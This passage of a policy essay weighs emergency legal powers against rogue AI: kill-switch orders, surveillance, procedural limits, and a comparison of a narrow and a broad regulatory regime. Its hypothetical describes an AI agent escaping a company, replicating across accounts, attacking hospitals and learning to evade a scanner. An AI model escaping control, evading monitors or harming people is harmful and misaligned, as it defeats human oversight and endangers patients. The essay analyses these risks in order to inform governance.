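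Even the visible kind of power has worked without much legal restraint so far. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains how the Commerce Department probably stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export law lets the department impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without the public notice that a new regulation needs. The department had used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

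Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible, but he thinks it far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote use of American technology, which suggests that members doubted the existing law went that far. Rozenshtein calls the order "standardless" and wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. The Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, so the company had reason to fear that officials were singling it out.

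In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado (2026) adds that officials presented their evidence orally and settled the dispute through private letters. Mythos 5 became available again only to about 100 vetted American institutions. No one published a standard for what had triggered the order or what would satisfy the government next time. Maldonado proposes written notice, time to fix the problem, deadlines and a right of appeal. She would also require the government to show that a model's dangerous ability is not already available elsewhere.

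The order did not last long, so it is not itself an example of entrenchment. But Anthropic had good commercial reasons to settle, and because it settled, no judge ruled on the power. The next administration can use it again. Nobody has written down what the power is for, so it will also be hard to show that the reason for it no longer applies.

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, written for the Cato Institute, AI law scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) warned that fear of AI catastrophe could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before there is an emergency. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argued that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, on what and when. They cited a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk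 that AI will someday destroy humanity.

With that much fear, a politician would gain little by opposing such powers. Goitein warns about emergency rule in general that leaders who want to govern by decree may be tempted to exploit a crisis or invent one. Rogue AI would be a convenient crisis, because few voters could judge for themselves whether hidden copies existed. Frazier's concern is less persuasive as an objection to all planning, and he doesn't seem to intend it that way. In an earlier article, *In Event of an (AI) Emergency*, Frazier (2024) treated which powers state legislatures might need, and for how long, as questions to study in advance.

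### Universal surveillance and world government

Bostrom's paper contains the best-known argument for far greater powers. He asks what would happen if someone discovered an easy way to destroy a city with ordinary materials. If even one person in a million wanted to use it and could not be deterred, there would be thousands of such people worldwide. He argues that censorship, punishment and control of materials would all fail, so only a state that watched everybody closely enough to intercept the preparations could prevent disaster. Dangers that involve rivalry between states, he argues, would also require strong global governance.

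Bostrom's paper describes what general protection against such discoveries would require. Critics often read it as a plan for mass surveillance, but he told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that it "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He wrote that he was leaving out almost all the disadvantages, and that readers should not infer that they were weak. Even *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay, treats his argument as one reason in favour that other reasons could outweigh.

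Whether Bostrom's argument applies to rogue AI depends on the hardware. He thinks restricting access to materials works very well against some dangers but is useless when the ingredients are everywhere. If a dangerous model needs a data centre, governments can control the data centres and leave people's homes alone. If it runs on a laptop, the situation is closer to his scenario of an easily destroyed city, and the case for watching everyone becomes much stronger. So the fact that AI needs less and less compute matters as much to his argument as to the one about thresholds.

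The economist Bryan Caplan worried about the opposite mistake. In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" describes one frightening possibility, that "overblown doomsday worries" become the excuse for uniting the world under one government, which then turns totalitarian. The chapter, published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Caplan had written on Econlib (2005) that the best thing about past totalitarian regimes was that the main ones did not last long. Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin died, and China relaxed after Mao. He thought a world government might last longer, partly because its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with.

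Cheap AI surveillance strengthens Caplan's argument, because a regime that needs fewer loyal officials has less to fear when they lose faith. But a national chip registry is much less than a world government. Caplan also admitted that of all the catastrophes in the book, only nuclear war gave him pause. Someone who takes rogue AI more seriously could accept his 5 percent estimate for lasting totalitarianism and still disagree with him. If the chance of extinction from AI were 10 percent and an off switch halved it, the risk would fall by 5 percentage points, as much as his entire estimate.

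Barnett and Scher make roughly that judgement. They rate the risk of harmful "lock-in", such as a permanent authoritarian regime, as medium under their own plan and high if the United States races to dominate AI alone. The ratings are rough and favour the plan, but they include authoritarianism among its risks.

### Whether refusing modest powers brings harsher ones

Some people who dislike emergency powers still think legislatures should grant a few in advance. They argue that frightened officials will use whatever tools they have after a disaster, and that without a careful law those tools will be crude.

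The events of June 2026 fit this argument. CEPA, a foreign policy institute in Washington, notes that the Trump administration repealed AI safety rules and reporting duties, then resorted to a sudden shutdown that hurt the people who use AI models to defend computer systems. Martijn Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, attributes the blunt response to the lack of milder remedies and of a trusted process for testing models. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, wants mandatory incident reports, more visibility into how companies use AI internally, and defined government powers "in place before the next major incident". TIME reported that a London think tank urged the British government to take powers to make technology companies share information and restrict access to their models in an emergency.

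On the other side, Frazier (2026) argues in *Beware of panic policies* that lawmakers should resist hasty bans most firmly when public demand for them is highest. That is good advice, but legislators have seldom followed it after an attack, which is why Rasser and Arnold want the rules written beforehand.

A better objection is that existing powers have not prevented harsher ones. Britain's broad new Terrorism Act took effect in February 2001, yet Parliament approved indefinite detention of foreign suspects that December. The United States already had a special court for intelligence wiretaps in 2001, but President Bush bypassed it. Modest powers may also give an agency the staff and budget to seek more.

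So the case for acting early is strong for procedural rules and weaker for new surveillance. A requirement to give written reasons, or to try a targeted fix before a shutdown, would restrain officials after a disaster and impose little burden before one. Incident reports would help investigators without exposing ordinary users. But a government that has never scanned private accounts does not need to start now to prevent worse scanning later. Any such law should also include explicit limits on what officials may do. The Civitas Institute, which wants Congress to require vetting of AI models, argues that congressional inaction does not entitle a president to act alone, but a president would find it harder to ignore an explicit ban.

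### Two imagined regimes

Imagine two countries, each with 50 million cloud accounts. Both pass a law against rogue AI in the same year:

| | Narrow regime | Broad regime |
|---|---|---|
| When officials may give orders | Rogue copies on at least 100 machines, or $10 million in damage | Whenever the minister sees "a threat to AI security" |
| Expiry | Orders after 30 days, the law after five years | None |
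| Who assesses the threat | Outside scientists who can read the agency's files and must publish | The agency, in secret |
| Whom officials watch | The 5,000 largest users of compute | All 50 million accounts |
| What happens to the data | Names and chip counts only, deleted after a year | Contents of flagged accounts, kept for ten years and open to other agencies |

Nothing serious happens for ten years. In the country with the narrow regime, the outside scientists report every year that they have found no rogue copies. When the law comes up for renewal in year five, few legislators attend the debate. The agency asks to watch 100,000 users because models now need less compute, and the legislature allows 20,000. In year ten, some members try to let the law lapse and nearly succeed, because the published evidence gives them a good argument. The regime has grown, but people outside the agency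 know by how much.

In the other country, the agency scans every account once a month. If the scan wrongly flags 0.1 percent of accounts, as in the earlier example, it produces 50,000 false alerts a month, or 6 million in ten years. In year two, the police find the stored files useful for fraud cases, and by year five most searches have nothing to do with AI. As in the British renewal debates, both sides cite the quiet years as evidence. No outsider has seen the agency's files, and the legislature never has to decide who is right because there is no renewal vote.

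In year eleven, an AI agent escapes from a mid-sized company, copies itself into 3,000 small accounts and begins attacking hospitals. The broad regime responds faster. If its next scan catches 99 percent of the copies, investigators receive 2,970 correct alerts and 50,000 false ones, so about one alert in 18 is correct. If investigators use AI to sort the alerts, they might contain the outbreak within days of the scan. But if the agent had learned how the scanner works, which is plausible after ten years of monthly scans, it might avoid detection altogether.

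The narrow regime detects none of the copies, because every account is far below its threshold. Its agency learns of the attack from the hospitals, perhaps two weeks later. The published triggers then allow the agency to order providers to scan all accounts for 30 days. Before each extension, the outside scientists must confirm that copies remain, and they can use random audits to decide when the scanning should stop.

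In both countries the government asks for more power. The agency with the broad regime already scans every cloud account, so it asks to scan home computers too, citing a real success. The government with the narrow regime wants to make the 30-day scans permanent. Experience after terrorist attacks suggests it would get part of what it asked for, perhaps two more years of scanning followed by another vote. By then the legislature would have the scientists' figures, and the hospitals' experience would be a strong argument against continuing the scans.

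The choice between the regimes depends mostly on how much damage a rogue AI could do in those two weeks. If the worst outcome is a few billion dollars in losses and some disrupted hospitals, ten years of scanning everybody's accounts is a lot to accept for a faster response. If an escaped system could do something irreversible in that time, the broad regime's speed could be worth having, even though that regime would be very hard to end. The narrow regime could make up some of the difference in speed by building its scanner in advance and switching it on only for drills and declared outbreaks. But because the scanner would already exist, an official who wanted to misuse it would only need to ignore the law.
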